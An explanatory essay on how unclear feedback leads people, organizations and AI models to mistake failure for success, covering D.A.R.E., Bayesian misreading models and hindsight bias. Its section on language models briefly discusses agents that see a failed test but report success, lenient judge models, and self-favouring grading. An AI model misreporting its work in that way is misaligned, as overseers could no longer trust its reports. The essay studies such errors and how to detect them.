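# How unclear feedback lets learners read failure as success

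## What it means to misread failure as success

A learner, whether a person, a firm or a computer program, improves by acting, looking at the result and changing course when the result is bad. When results are unclear, the learner can mistake a failure for a success and keep doing what failed. Psychologists and organizational researchers have studied this error for decades. Computer scientists now look for it in language models, the programs behind chatbots, because developers often have these models grade work, including their own output.

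The history of Drug Abuse Resistance Education (D.A.R.E.), an American programme in which police officers teach schoolchildren to refuse drugs, shows what the error can look like and how hard it can be to pin down. Berman and Fox (2009), in *The Complicated Relationship between Research and Practice*, count more than 30 evaluations that found negligible long-term effects on teenage drug use, which the programme was meant to reduce. Dennis Rosenbaum of the University of Illinois at Chicago released one evaluation in 1998 that followed 1,798 pupils and linked the course to drug use 3 to 5 percentage points higher among suburban youth. Surveys about relations between pupils and the police, however, had favourable results. A Massachusetts school superintendent conceded that D.A.R.E. apparently could not show a reduction in drug use, then asked, "Does it produce favorable relationships between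 police and kids?" Many districts kept the programme on similar grounds, and in 2009 about 75 per cent of American school districts still taught it.

D.A.R.E. failed on the main measure but did well on a secondary one, and districts judged it by the secondary one. That doesn't mean every such district made a mistake. One school board member thought it "silly" to expect D.A.R.E. alone to lower drug use, and a town may reasonably pay for better relations with its police. Officials who had that goal for the programme before the evaluations came in were judging it by their own standard, but those who adopted the goal afterwards may have been treating a failure as a success.

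### The learning cycle

Learning from experience has four steps: act, observe, interpret and adjust. A school district, for example, runs a course, reads the surveys, decides whether the figures amount to success, and then keeps, changes or drops the course. Levitt and March (1988), in their research review *Organizational Learning*, state that in the adjustment step an organization becomes more likely to use a routine if the routine met a target, and less likely if it missed. They add that organizations distinguish more sharply between success and failure than between degrees of either, so a small shift in interpretation near the line between success and failure can reverse what an organization does next.

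The misreading occurs at the third step, when the learner judges whether the result was a success. A learner can make this mistake even after observing the result correctly, as the superintendent did with the drug figures, and even while following the sound policy of repeating what works. By the rule just given, falsely judging a failure to be a success does more harm than missing a lesson, because it makes the learner more likely to repeat the failed routine.

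Levitt and March call learning "superstitious" when the experience of learning is compelling but the learner is wrong about how actions and outcomes are connected. This often happens when judgments of success hardly depend on what the learner did. In very good times, or with low targets, only an exceptionally bad routine will register as a failure, so the organization strengthens whatever routines it happens to be following and neglects the rest. What they call a "competency trap" looks similar from outside. A firm gets good results from an inferior procedure because it has practised it for years, and it never gains enough experience with the better one to make switching worthwhile. Because that firm has read its results correctly, persistence with a poor method is by itself weak evidence of misreading.

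### Ambiguous, noisy, delayed and missing feedback

Feedback is ambiguous when a result reasonably supports more than one reading of how well the learner did. The D.A.R.E. surveys were ambiguous. Noisy feedback has one clear reading that is sometimes wrong by chance. For example, a negative pregnancy test means "not pregnant", but occasionally the woman is pregnant. Delayed feedback comes after the learner has moved on. In Rosenbaum's evaluation, the early gains from D.A.R.E., such as better attitudes to the police and more confidence in refusing drugs, wore off within one or two years. A school that judged the course in its final week would have seen the gains but missed their disappearance.

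Feedback can also be missing. Didau (2015), in *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?*, repeats the psychologist Robin Hogarth's contrast between the meteorologist, who soon learns whether it rained, and the emergency-room physician, who may never hear what happened to a patient. Hogarth calls a setting "wicked" when feedback is absent or biased and "kind" when it is accurate and reliable. In later work, Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer define the terms by how closely the setting where someone learns matches the setting where they apply the lesson, and they treat a close match as necessary for accurate inference.

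These problems have different remedies. Repetition reduces noise, because chance errors tend to average out. Waiting longer deals with delay, and keeping records recovers some of what is missing. Ambiguity is harder to resolve. A district could survey ten times as many pupils and measure drug use and attitudes to the police very precisely, but it would be no closer to knowing which one to judge the programme by.

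Ambiguity has at least four sources, and the most obvious is having several measures of success. Audia and Brion (2006), in *Reluctant to change*, point out that *Business Week* ranked large American companies on eight criteria of success that often diverged considerably. A chief executive could nearly always find one on which the company ranked well.

Even with a single measure, people may disagree about the line between success and failure, which researchers call the aspiration level. Organizations commonly base it on their own past results or on the results of others, and either basis can mislead. Levitt and March observe that if the target follows recent performance very closely, whether an organization lands above or below it is almost a matter of chance. Comparison with others can mislead when people choose peers that make their own results look good. In an experiment that Audia, Brion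 and Greve (2015) report in *Self-Assessment, Self-Enhancement, and the Choice of Comparison Organizations*, people in a frame of mind to see themselves favourably were more likely to choose weaker and less similar organizations for comparison. Disagreement about the line can also reduce complacency. Rivals inside an organization, and new leaders assessing their predecessors, tend to judge harshly, and Levitt and March expect organizations to evaluate outcomes more negatively, or at least less uniformly, than individuals do.

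A learner seldom knows what would have happened otherwise. Drug use may rise in a town with D.A.R.E. and might have risen further without it. The standard remedy is a comparison group, but it is hard to keep that group from getting similar treatment. When Zili Sloboda of the University of Akron tested a revised D.A.R.E. curriculum in six cities, most pupils in the comparison schools were getting some other drug education, which made the curriculum's effect harder to detect. Rosenbaum replied that all research on drug prevention faces this difficulty and that it was no excuse in so large a study. Many local officials told interviewers that their own version of D.A.R.E. was better than average, and a national evaluation could not prove any single district wrong.

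Finally, one outcome can have several causes. Levitt and March note that leaders tend to credit successes to their own actions and blame failures on other people or outside forces. Advocates of a policy tend to see its failure as a sign that people didn't pursue it vigorously enough, and therefore as a reason to do more of the same.

### Three explanations of a wrong verdict

A learner can wrongly report success in three ways. A blind spot in the feedback may have hidden the failure from everyone, the learner may have misread feedback that did show it, or the learner may have seen the failure and concealed it. The final report may read the same in every case, but the remedies differ. Fixing a blind spot requires a better measure, fixing a misreading requires a better or more detached reader, and preventing concealment requires giving the learner a reason to be honest.

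Telling unclear feedback, misreading and concealment apart first requires a measure of the outcome that the learner neither produces nor interprets. Without it, nobody can establish that the learner's verdict is wrong. The next step is to give the learner's information, and nothing more, to a competent outsider with no stake in the result. If the outsider cannot find the failure either, the feedback was at fault. If the outsider finds it easily, the learner may have misread the result or concealed the failure, and determining which takes evidence of what the learner believed. Someone who has honestly misread a result will act on the verdict in private, even when they could lose by it, for instance by staking money on a repeat. Someone who is concealing a failure is more likely to praise the project in public while moving staff off it, or to give different verdicts to different audiences.

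Ignorance of the negative findings about D.A.R.E. does little to explain why the districts in one study kept the programme. *Good reasons for ignoring good evaluation* (Birkeland, Murphy-Graham and Weiss, 2005) draws on interviews with officials in 16 districts, half of which were using D.A.R.E. in 2001. Carol Weiss, a Harvard specialist in how research reaches policy, had initially supposed that districts kept the programme because they had not heard about the findings, but almost all the officials knew of them, and some had cut the stories out of the newspaper. Six districts had dropped the programme a few years earlier, partly because of the findings. The team had deliberately chosen states where large evaluations had taken place, so officials elsewhere may have known less. Weiss attributed the decision to continue to a mixture of "rationality and rationalization", but interviews are a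 poor way to measure how much of each there was.

The conduct of the national organization is harder to classify, because people may publicly deny a failure, even fiercely, whether they are concealing it or sincerely misreading it. D.A.R.E. America disputed unfavourable studies for most of a decade, and Rosenbaum accuses it of using lawyers to threaten critics, which looks like concealment. But one of its regional directors thought that Glenn Levant, then its head, took the criticism personally because the programme "was his baby", which would fit a sincere misreading just as well. In 2001 Levant told *The New York Times*, "I'm not saying it was effective, but it was state of the art".

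In a more controlled laboratory study, Audia and Brion asked 89 undergraduates to manage an imaginary radio station, gave some of them conflicting audience figures, and afterwards asked what the figures had been. Participants whose station had fallen to a 1 per cent share of listeners recalled 1.79 per cent on average, and those whose station had risen to 9 per cent recalled 8.98 per cent. This accurate recall rules out the explanation that participants failed to see the poor result. Some nonetheless gave more weight to the less important figure, and Audia and Brion allow that they may have been unaware of doing so or unwilling to admit it. Accurate recall does not rule out either explanation. Asking people what they had expected is even less reliable because of hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate, once the outcome is known, how well one foresaw it.

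### Language models, agents, judges and reinforcement learning

A large language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to generate, translate or summarize text. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes training as the repeated adjustment of the model's weights, the numbers that play an important part in determining its output. The "adjust" step of the learning cycle can therefore happen in two ways. The model can revise a draft within a conversation, which leaves its weights unchanged, or training can change the weights, so the lesson carries over to later tasks.

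An AI agent is a system that uses such a model to take actions as well as to write. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, says this ability to act directly on an environment separates agents from earlier generative models. An agent may edit files, run a program, read the output and decide what to do next. At the end it commonly reports whether the task is done, and that report is an interpretation of its own results.

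A language model judge is a language model that grades the output of a model. In the usual arrangement, which *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) describes, the judge scores another model's output against criteria such as correctness or relevance, but nothing prevents a developer from giving a model its own work to grade. Judges can look better than they are. Suppose that 90 of 100 answers are good and a judge approves all 100. It agrees with a human grader on 90 per cent of the answers and has caught none of the failures. Statisticians correct for this with a quantity called kappa:

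κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. For the judge that approves everything, both equal 0.9 and kappa is zero. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compared 21 judge models and found that raw agreement overstated chance-corrected performance by 33 to 41 percentage points for every model.

In reinforcement learning, developers train a model by rewarding desirable outputs and penalizing undesirable ones. This closely resembles the trial-and-error rule that Levitt and March give for organizations. Developers can base the reward on an objective test if one exists, such as whether a mathematical proof is correct, or on a judge's verdict if none does, as with an essay or a piece of advice. If the judge passes failed work, the training will reinforce whatever produced the failure.

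The three explanations also apply fairly well to agents. Suppose an agent writes faulty software and reports that it works. The tests may not have covered the faulty part, the agent may have treated a failed test's error message as a harmless warning, or it may have recognized the failure and reported a pass anyway. Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering, but these steps don't always show which explanation is correct. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) cites several studies in which the written steps rationalized a conclusion the model had already reached. A chain of thought that contains only innocent reasoning is therefore weak evidence that the agent made an honest mistake, though one that records the failure just before a claim of success is good evidence that the failure was visible to the agent.

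### Whether "self-serving" fits a model

Calling a person's misreading self-serving attributes a motive to them. Psychologists use the term self-enhancement for judging one's own performance so as to keep a good opinion of oneself. A favourable error doesn't prove this motive, even in people, because they also ignore sample size or give too much weight to recent events, and those errors sometimes happen to flatter them. The motive therefore has to be tested. *Self-Consistency, self-enhancement, and accuracy in reactions to feedback* gave 172 people good or bad news about their performance on anagrams. Its model predicted that their feelings would follow self-enhancement, while their opinion of the feedback's accuracy would depend on whether it agreed with what they already thought of themselves. The results generally supported the model. The wish to look good may therefore determine how people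 feel about a failure but not whether they believe they failed.

Whether a language model has anything like a self-image to protect is an empirical question that its outward behaviour cannot answer. A model could rate its own work too highly because its training text is full of people announcing success, or because graders rewarded confident reports. Neither explanation requires a self-image. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) asked five models, all now old, to rate their motivation before and after a range of tasks, and compared the ratings with the models' choices and performance. It acknowledges that a model may be unable to describe its own motivational state.

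*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) tests a rival explanation, that models which favour themselves are only playing a role. In six studies, the experimenters told models to be "neutral and unbiased". The instruction reduced the bias slightly in one study and had no effect in the other five. This is evidence against role-play, as the paper concludes, but the remaining bias could as easily be a statistical habit as a motive. A more informative experiment, for both people and models, would keep the work the same and change only whose work it appears to be. A difference in the verdict would show that apparent authorship affects the judgement, but would not explain why.

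## Formal models of learning from evidence that can be read two ways

Economists have modelled learners that reason correctly except for one specified flaw, to find out how far that flaw alone can mislead them. Although these learners have no wish for good news, they can become certain that a failing method works, and under some conditions more evidence makes them more certain.

### The misreading threshold

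*First Impressions Matter* (Rabin and Schrag, 1999) presents the simplest of these models. A learner considers two hypotheses, here that its method works and that its method fails, and at first thinks them equally likely. It then receives signals one at a time, each favourable or unfavourable. Each signal independently points to the truth with probability θ, which is between 0.5 and 1. If a signal agrees with the hypothesis the learner currently thinks more likely, the learner reads it correctly. If a signal disagrees, there is a probability q, the misreading rate, that the learner misreads it as agreeing. The learner doesn't know that it misreads signals, so it applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability using new evidence, as though every reading were correct.

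Since all signals are equally strong, the learner's confidence depends only on its lead, the number of favourable readings minus the number of unfavourable ones. The odds that the method works grow by a factor of θ/(1 − θ) with each unit of lead. With θ = 0.6 that factor is 1.5, so a lead of ten gives odds of about 58 to 1.

Suppose now that the method fails but the learner has come to believe that it works. A favourable reading can arise in two ways. The signal may really be favourable, by chance, which has probability 1 − θ. Or the signal may be unfavourable, with probability θ, and the learner misreads it, with probability q. The share of favourable readings is therefore

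(1 − θ) + θq

With θ = 0.6, 60 per cent of signals are unfavourable, so a learner that never misreads gets 40 per cent favourable readings. A misreading rate of q = 0.1 adds 0.06 and brings the share to 0.46. Unfavourable readings are still more frequent, so the lead of favourable readings shrinks by 0.08 per signal on average, and the learner eventually drops its mistaken belief. At q = 0.3, the share is 0.40 + 0.18 = 0.58, and the lead grows by 0.16 per signal on average.

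The learner crosses from one condition to the other when the share passes one half:

(1 − θ) + θq > 1/2

θq > θ − 1/2

q > 1 − 1/(2θ)

The threshold is 0.44 for θ = 0.9, about 0.17 for θ = 0.6 and 0.09 for θ = 0.55, so less misreading is enough to sustain a false belief when the signals are weaker.

More data does not help above the threshold because the learner interprets every new signal with the same bias. Unlike chance errors, these misreadings all favour the current belief. After 1,000 signals at q = 0.3, a learner that had kept its belief throughout would have counted about 160 more favourable signals than unfavourable ones, whereas an accurate reader would have counted about 600 unfavourable signals and 400 favourable ones.

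A learner above the threshold can still escape if a run of unfavourable readings brings its lead back to zero, where it has no opinion to confirm and reads accurately again. By a standard result about random walks, the probability of ever returning to zero from a lead of one is the share of unfavourable readings divided by the share of favourable ones, which is 0.42/0.58, or about 0.72. The learner therefore has a 28 per cent chance of never returning. If its first signal had correctly told it that the method fails, that chance would be 61 per cent, because its misreadings would then favour a true belief. The first signal misleads it with probability 0.4 and informs it with probability 0.6, so the chances of ending up wrong and right are in the ratio 0.4 × 0.28 to 0.6 × 0.61. By Rabin and Schrag's formula, about 23 per cent of such learners become certain of the wrong answer. Among those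 that start out 60 per cent confident in the failing method, the figure is 44 per cent.

Rabin and Schrag also prove that any misreading, however rare, will almost always preserve a mistaken initial belief if the signals are weak enough. With θ = 0.551, q = 1/3 and an initial confidence of 60 per cent, the learner has nearly an 80 per cent chance of never correcting its error. They caution that people may not pay attention to signals as weak as the theorem requires.

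Dividing the same data among more readers helps, but only if they have no prior opinion. If 1,000 people each read one signal before forming an opinion, and someone else adds up their reports, no information is lost. One person who reads all 1,000 signals in sequence may extract far less. Dividing the signals among 1,000 people who already believe in the method would not have this advantage.

The threshold depends on whether the learner reverses unfavourable signals or overlooks them. Rabin and Schrag expect both kinds of learner to behave in much the same way, and qualitatively they do. But overlooking a signal only removes one count from the true side, while reversing it also adds one to the false side. With overlooking, the false belief grows only if 1 − θ exceeds θ(1 − q), so the threshold is 2 − 1/θ, double the earlier one. For θ = 0.6, the learner would have to overlook a third of the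 unfavourable signals.

### Storing the reading instead of the signal

Rabin and Schrag take the misreading rate as given. Fryer, Harms and Jackson (2017), in *Updating Beliefs when Evidence is Open to Interpretation*, derive it from a limit on memory. In their model some signals are clear and others are ambiguous. Ambiguous signals are equally common whether the method works or fails, so in the long run a learner should ignore them. But the learner often has to act at once on what it has just seen, so it settles on the reading that its current belief makes more likely. It then remembers only that reading and not that the signal was ambiguous.

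Fryer and colleagues illustrate this with two learners who see the same twelve observations. Three are favourable, two are unfavourable, five are ambiguous and two contain nothing. A clear signal is correct two times in three, so each favourable reading doubles the odds that the method works and each unfavourable one halves them. One learner starts 75 per cent confident in the method and the other 25 per cent. Carried through to the end, the calculation gives these results:

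| Starting confidence | Stored readings, favourable to unfavourable | Final confidence | Final confidence if the learner remembers the raw signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 8 to 2 | 99.5% | 86% |
| 25% | 3 to 7 | 2% | 40% |

If both learners remember the raw signals, they know which five were ambiguous and leave them out. They then have the same net evidence, one favourable signal, and both become slightly more confident. With enough further data, both would reach the truth. If learners store only their readings of the signals, their beliefs can instead move apart permanently.

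The threshold has the same form as before. Let π be the share of signals that are ambiguous, and let θ again be the probability that a clear signal is correct. A learner that wrongly believes in its method reads every ambiguous signal as favourable, plus the clear ones that are favourable by chance:

π + (1 − π)(1 − θ) = (1 − θ) + θπ

This is Rabin and Schrag's expression with π in place of q, so a false belief can last if π exceeds 1 − 1/(2θ). In the example, the threshold is one quarter and half the signals are ambiguous.

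Storing readings is reasonable for a learner that cares mainly about its next decision, because its current belief is then the best available guide to an unclear case. A learner with a longer horizon does better if it reads ambiguous signals at random for a long initial period and only then uses its belief to interpret them. Fryer and colleagues prove that this method can bring a patient enough learner arbitrarily close to the results it would get if it knew the truth from the start. The random readings cause some early mistakes, but they prevent the learner's belief from biasing the evidence it stores during that period.

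In a second version of their model, signals are measurements on a continuous scale, and the learner pulls each one towards its current estimate before recording it. Some bias always remains, so no threshold separates harmless from harmful cases. If the learner's initial opinion should count as much as a single measurement, its influence should fade as measurements accumulate. In this model, the initial opinion keeps half the total weight forever, and the first measurement keeps a sixth.

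### Blaming circumstances for a shortfall

A learner can also read every result correctly and still draw the wrong lesson. *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, 2018) models a learner whose results depend on its ability, on outside circumstances and on how well its actions suit those circumstances. The learner is certain that its ability is higher than it is. When results are worse than it expected, it therefore concludes that circumstances are worse than it thought, and it adjusts its actions accordingly.

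One of their cases is drug policy. A policymaker chooses how liberal the drug laws should be, and the public's well-being, as far as drug-related crime affects it, is

a + φ − L(e − φ)

where a is the policymaker's ability or the power of the available policy tools, φ is the underlying condition of the population, e is the policy and L is the loss from a policy that doesn't fit that condition. The best policy sets e equal to φ. To make the arithmetic easy, let the true values of a and φ both be zero, let the policymaker believe that a is 1, and let the loss be two ninths of the squared mismatch, at least for mismatches of up to two points. Suppose also that she keeps each policy long enough to learn its average result.

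She starts with the right policy, e = 0, and expects a result of 1 but gets 0. To explain the shortfall, she decides that conditions are 0.84 worse than she had supposed, and that the law, which now looks too liberal by 0.84, lowers the result by a further 0.16. She therefore tightens the law. But the old law was right, so the change does damage, which she takes as proof that conditions are even worse.

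| Stage | Policy | Result she expects | Actual result | Her new estimate of conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | −0.84 |
| Second | −0.84 | 0.16 | −0.16 | −1.14 |
| Third | −1.14 | −0.14 | −0.29 | −1.28 |
| In the long run | −1.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −1.50 |

In the long run she expects −0.5 and gets −0.5, so nothing prompts her to look again, although the policy she abandoned at the start would have given 0. She now expects so little that a poor result looks like the best anyone could have managed. If the law had stayed fixed, her estimate of conditions would have stopped at −0.84 and done no harm. Because she could change the law in response to what she learned, both her beliefs and her results got worse.

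Heidhues and colleagues show that the mistake grows when wrong actions do more harm, because the learner needs a more pessimistic view of the world to explain larger self-inflicted losses. Underestimating one's ability is much less damaging. A policymaker who thought that a was −1 would be pleasantly surprised, loosen the law too far, see the results worsen and partly reverse her conclusion. With the same loss function, her final loss would be 0.16 instead of 0.50.

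In some settings the error does no damage. Suppose a team member only has to decide how hard to work, and the right amount depends on the team's total ability. Someone who overrates himself will underrate his colleagues by just enough to get the total right, and will choose the best level of effort. If he instead has to decide how much work to delegate, he needs to know his own ability and his colleagues' separately, and the same misjudgement leads him to keep too much for himself.

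Heidhues and colleagues also find that once the learner's actions have settled, it cannot detect the problem by checking its past forecasts, even with unlimited data, because the remaining errors look exactly like chance. If something forced it to keep trying two different actions, it would discover that it had misjudged the difference between them. *Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning* reports an experiment that supports the theory. Giving biased participants the chance to experiment and gather new information sometimes made their beliefs worse.

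### What the models take for granted

Each model's result depends on an assumption that someone would have to check in a real case. Rabin and Schrag's learner misreads signals at a constant rate, however confident it is, and never reinterprets an old signal after changing its mind. They think it more realistic for the rate to rise with confidence, and conjecture that their main results would still hold if it did. Fryer and colleagues' learner has to forget that a signal was ambiguous, so good records would prevent the error. Heidhues and colleagues' learner needs a belief about its own ability that no result can lower. They defend this assumption by arguing that people are very reluctant to think less of themselves. They also show that a learner who is initially unsure of its ability reaches the same outcome if it consistently overestimates its own contribution.

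None of the three papers measures how often real people or organizations misread results about their own work. A threshold of one sixth is useful only to someone who knows how reliable the signals are and how often the learner misreads them. Finding out both requires an independent measure of the outcome. A learner's confidence in a failed method does not show which model applies, because all three can lead to it.

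Learners in the two models of misreading do not favour good news either. They protect whatever they already believe. When a method fails, 23 per cent of neutral learners become certain that it works, and by symmetry the same share become certain that a working method fails. A general tendency to mistake failure for success therefore requires something more, such as learners who usually start out optimistic or who demand less proof of welcome results.

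In an online experiment by Fryer and colleagues, 608 participants judged summaries of research on climate change and the death penalty. Participants tended to read evidence that agreed with them as stronger support than it was, but they read opposing evidence fairly accurately. The finding is tentative because the experiment may have had too few people in each group to establish it. If it holds up, it contradicts both models, in which a false belief survives because the learner reads opposing or unclear signals as support.

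### Whether such readings can be rational

It often makes sense to read an unclear result in the light of what one already knows. Rabin and Schrag give the example of a teacher who marks an unclear exam answer generously because the pupil has previously shown a good grasp of the subject. That may be a fair guess at what the pupil meant. The teacher goes wrong by later citing the mark as new evidence of the pupil's ability, because the earlier opinion then counts twice. Similarly, the learner in Fryer and colleagues' example who starts 75 per cent confident in the method should think an ambiguous signal 58 per cent likely to have been originally favourable, but should not change its confidence in the method. A language model trained on its own most frequent answers runs a similar risk, because its existing tendencies supply the evidence for strengthening them.

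Philosophers have defended the subtler practice of examining unwelcome evidence more closely than welcome evidence. Thomas Kelly, in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* (2008), discusses experiments in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same mixed set of studies and moved further apart. They gave contrary studies more attention than agreeable ones, but many of the flaws they found were real, and a real flaw is a good reason to distrust a study, whatever made the reader look for it. Kelly does not defend dismissing evidence simply because it is contrary. People who do that will end up with whichever view the evidence happened to favour first, and he thinks the order in which evidence arrives should make no difference to what it is reasonable to believe.

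People put the same uneven effort into finding explanations. Suppose a state with the death penalty has fewer murders than its neighbour. A believer in deterrence takes this as confirmation and stops there, while a sceptic searches for another cause and may find a plausible one. How far a fact supports a hypothesis depends on which rival explanations a person knows of, so a sceptic who finds one is right to be less impressed. Both have seen the same figures, but their evidence now differs in the broad sense that includes the explanations each has thought of. Kelly concludes that each can reasonably believe what their own total evidence supports.

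Kelly's defence covers only people who don't know that they do this. Someone who does know can tell which way their collection of flaws and explanations is likely to be biased, so Kelly thinks they should be less confident. He compares them to a person whose only source of news about a man called Leopold reports everything bad about him and nothing good. That person can reasonably have a low opinion of Leopold until they find out that the source leaves out the good. By this standard, a manager who looks for special circumstances behind every bad quarter, but never behind a good one, can be reasonable only while unaware of the pattern.

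Kevin Dorst, in *Rational Polarization* (2023), argues that a shift in opinion can be rational even when the person can predict it. This conflicts with a rule of standard Bayesian reasoning called the conservation of expected evidence, which requires today's confidence to equal the average of the confidence levels one might have after seeing the evidence, each weighted by its probability. Under this rule, people should not be able to predict which way the evidence will move their opinion on average.

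Suppose a trial of a method has gone badly, and its inventor thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the trial was flawed. If it was, she has a 50 per cent chance of finding the flaw. She therefore has a 1/4 chance of finding one and becoming certain that the trial was flawed. If she finds nothing, Bayes' rule lowers her probability of a flaw from 1/2 to 1/3. Her average probability after the search is 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/2, the same as before it, as the rule requires. But finding nothing is hard to interpret, because she may have searched badly. If she lowers her probability only to 0.4, her average becomes 0.55, a rise she could have predicted before she began. The search still makes her more accurate. Her error, measured as the average squared distance from the truth, falls from 0.25 to 0.170, compared with 0.167 if she had followed Bayes' rule exactly.

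Dorst calls evidence ambiguous when the rational response to it is not obvious, which is narrower than saying that a result supports two readings. He counts an update as rational if it respects the value of evidence, meaning roughly that a person should expect beforehand to make better decisions with the evidence than without it. On that assumption, he proves that ambiguity is necessary and sufficient for predictable polarization to be rational. His defence is designed to hold even when people know which way their evidence leans, whereas Kelly's fails in that case.

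*Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization*, a reply posted on the online forum LessWrong, defends the standard rule. The rule implies that if the inventor can foresee that her average will be 0.55, either her present opinion or her planned response is wrong. The example partly supports this. If she searched a hundred failed trials, half of them flawed, her opinions would imply that about 55 were flawed, so she would excuse some real failures. Dropping to 1/3 after a search that finds no flaw would remove the error. Whether rationality requires this depends on whether she can know that 1/3 is the right response, and on Dorst's account ambiguity prevents her from knowing it.

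The theorem does not establish how often people are in this position. In an earlier essay for Phenomenal World, Dorst concedes that he can show only that people's actual habits of interpretation could be rational, not that they are. To find out for a particular person, someone would need to know how often that person's searches missed real flaws. A person with such a record could use it to work out the right response to a fruitless search, and would then have much less ambiguity to appeal to.

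## Memory experiments on hindsight bias

The policymaker in Heidhues and colleagues' model notices a shortfall because she remembers what she expected. Hindsight bias can distort such memories, making people think they had expected the actual outcome. A failure that no longer looks surprising may give the learner no reason to change, so researchers have long suspected that the bias stops people from learning. They have tested for this effect far less often than for the bias itself.

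### Fischhoff's experiments

Baruch Fischhoff published the first experiments in 1975, and a medical journal later reprinted them as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003). He gave students a 150-word account of the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The Gurkhas were few but brave, and the mountains suited their tactics. The British officers learned caution only after sharp defeats. One group of 20 students read only this account. Four more groups of 20 read it with a final sentence stating an outcome as fact. Each of these four groups got a different outcome, and only one, a British victory, was true. All the students then estimated, from the account, how likely each outcome had been.

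| Outcome | Estimate by students told no outcome | Estimate by students told that this outcome occurred |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff ran the procedure six times, using the war between the British and the Gurkhas, a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 and two psychotherapy cases. In all 24 comparisons, students thought an outcome more likely if they had heard that it happened, by 10.8 percentage points on average. The outcome they heard also affected which facts they considered important. Students who heard that the British had won rated the importance of the officers' hard-won caution at 5.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.1 among those who heard that the Gurkhas had won.

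Fischhoff acknowledged that this does not prove an error, because someone who learns that the British won has learned something about colonial wars and may be right to raise the estimate. He therefore told another 80 students an outcome and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. Their estimates for that outcome still averaged 9.2 points higher than those of uninformed students, so they had largely failed to set the knowledge aside. The Gurkha account produced only about one point of bias on average this time, which Fischhoff attributed to sampling error. In a third experiment, 94 students guessed how other students who did not know the outcome had answered. Guessers who knew the outcome guessed 8.7 points higher than guessers who did not.

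Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth also tested how well people remember predictions they have actually made. Shortly before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, participants estimated the chances of various events, such as a meeting between Nixon and Chairman Mao. Two weeks to six months after the visits, they tried to recall their estimates and said which events they thought had occurred. They remembered their estimates as higher than they had been for events they believed had happened, and lower for the rest. Although many events they had originally called nearly impossible did happen, almost none of the events they remembered calling unlikely had happened.

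Attempts to repeat the experiments with written accounts have had mixed results. An online atlas of replications lists three in its entry for Fischhoff (1975), *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*. Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment in which people try to ignore the outcome, with 890 participants, and found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, the average person who knows the outcome gives a higher estimate than about 73 per cent of those who don't. The atlas records the other two, by Pinto (2024) and by Seda, Fatori and Batistuzzo (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, as failures. The size of the effect with Fischhoff's materials is therefore uncertain, but the evidence for hindsight bias no longer depends on them. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, count more than 800 papers on it, in settings from elections to medical diagnosis.

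### How researchers measure the bias

The experiment with the 80 students used what researchers call the hypothetical design. One group knows the outcome but answers as if it did not, another group does not know the outcome, and the bias is the difference between their average estimates. The Nixon study used the memory design, in which the same people make an estimate, learn the outcome and then try to recall their original estimate.

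Monti and Legrenzi (2009), in *Investment Decision-Making and Hindsight Bias*, illustrate the memory design with an investor who forecasts 45, sees an outcome of 65 and remembers having forecast 53. The calculation is:

Bias = 53 − 45 = 8

Share of the distance to the outcome = 8 / (65 − 45) = 0.4

The investor was wrong by 20 but believes she was wrong by only 12.

People forget some of their estimates whether or not they learn the answers, so a memory experiment also needs control questions whose answers participants never learn. Bernstein, Aßfalg and colleagues (2016) explain in *Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight Bias* that wrongly recalled estimates on these questions scatter both towards and away from the answer. Hindsight bias is the additional shift towards the answer in the estimates people recall after learning it.

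Roese and Vohs distinguish three levels of hindsight bias. Memory distortion ("I said it would happen") is a false memory of one's own earlier estimate. Inevitability ("It had to happen") is a belief about the world, and foreseeability ("I knew it would happen") is a belief about one's own ability to predict events. A manager may correctly remember forecasting a success and still conclude that the project was bound to fail. Experiments by Nestler and colleagues have partly separated the levels, though Roese and Vohs call the evidence sparse.

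### Causes of the bias, including motive

Much of hindsight bias seems to come from ordinary attempts to make sense of events. Knowing an outcome brings to mind the facts that fit it, and a good explanation makes the outcome look predictable. Yopchick and Kim, whose experiment Bernstein and colleagues describe, had people read about a fictional battle between two armies. Readers who learned that the army with better troop discipline had won showed hindsight bias. An irrelevant fact about the winner produced no bias. When the less disciplined army had won, the bias reversed, and readers thought an uninformed person would have found the actual outcome less likely than the alternative.

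People also treat the ease of explaining an outcome as evidence that it was foreseeable. In several studies that Roese and Vohs review, participants who had to give two reasons for an outcome found it more foreseeable than those who had to give ten, presumably because ten reasons are hard to find.

Motives mostly affect how foreseeable an outcome seems in hindsight. People with a strong need to see the world as orderly show more hindsight bias. The wish to think well of oneself has less consistent effects. After a failure they could have controlled, such as a setback at work, people tend to say that nobody could have seen it coming, since admitting otherwise would invite blame. Bystanders can claim foresight without that risk. When Benjamin Netanyahu lost the Israeli election of 1999, his disappointed supporters showed more hindsight bias than his opponents did.

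Depression may alter this pattern. In two experiments with imagined everyday events, *Hindsight bias in depression* found that people with more depressive symptoms judged bad outcomes, but not good ones, to be more foreseeable and more inevitable. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that everyone uses hindsight to feel better. However, the experiments compared people who already differed in their symptoms, so they cannot show that depression caused the difference.

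The effect of control is the most important of these findings for a learner judging its own work. Self-protection should make people less likely to claim that they foresaw their own failures. They may still fail to learn if they excuse a failure as unforeseeable and so see no reason to change their method, but hindsight bias would not be the cause.

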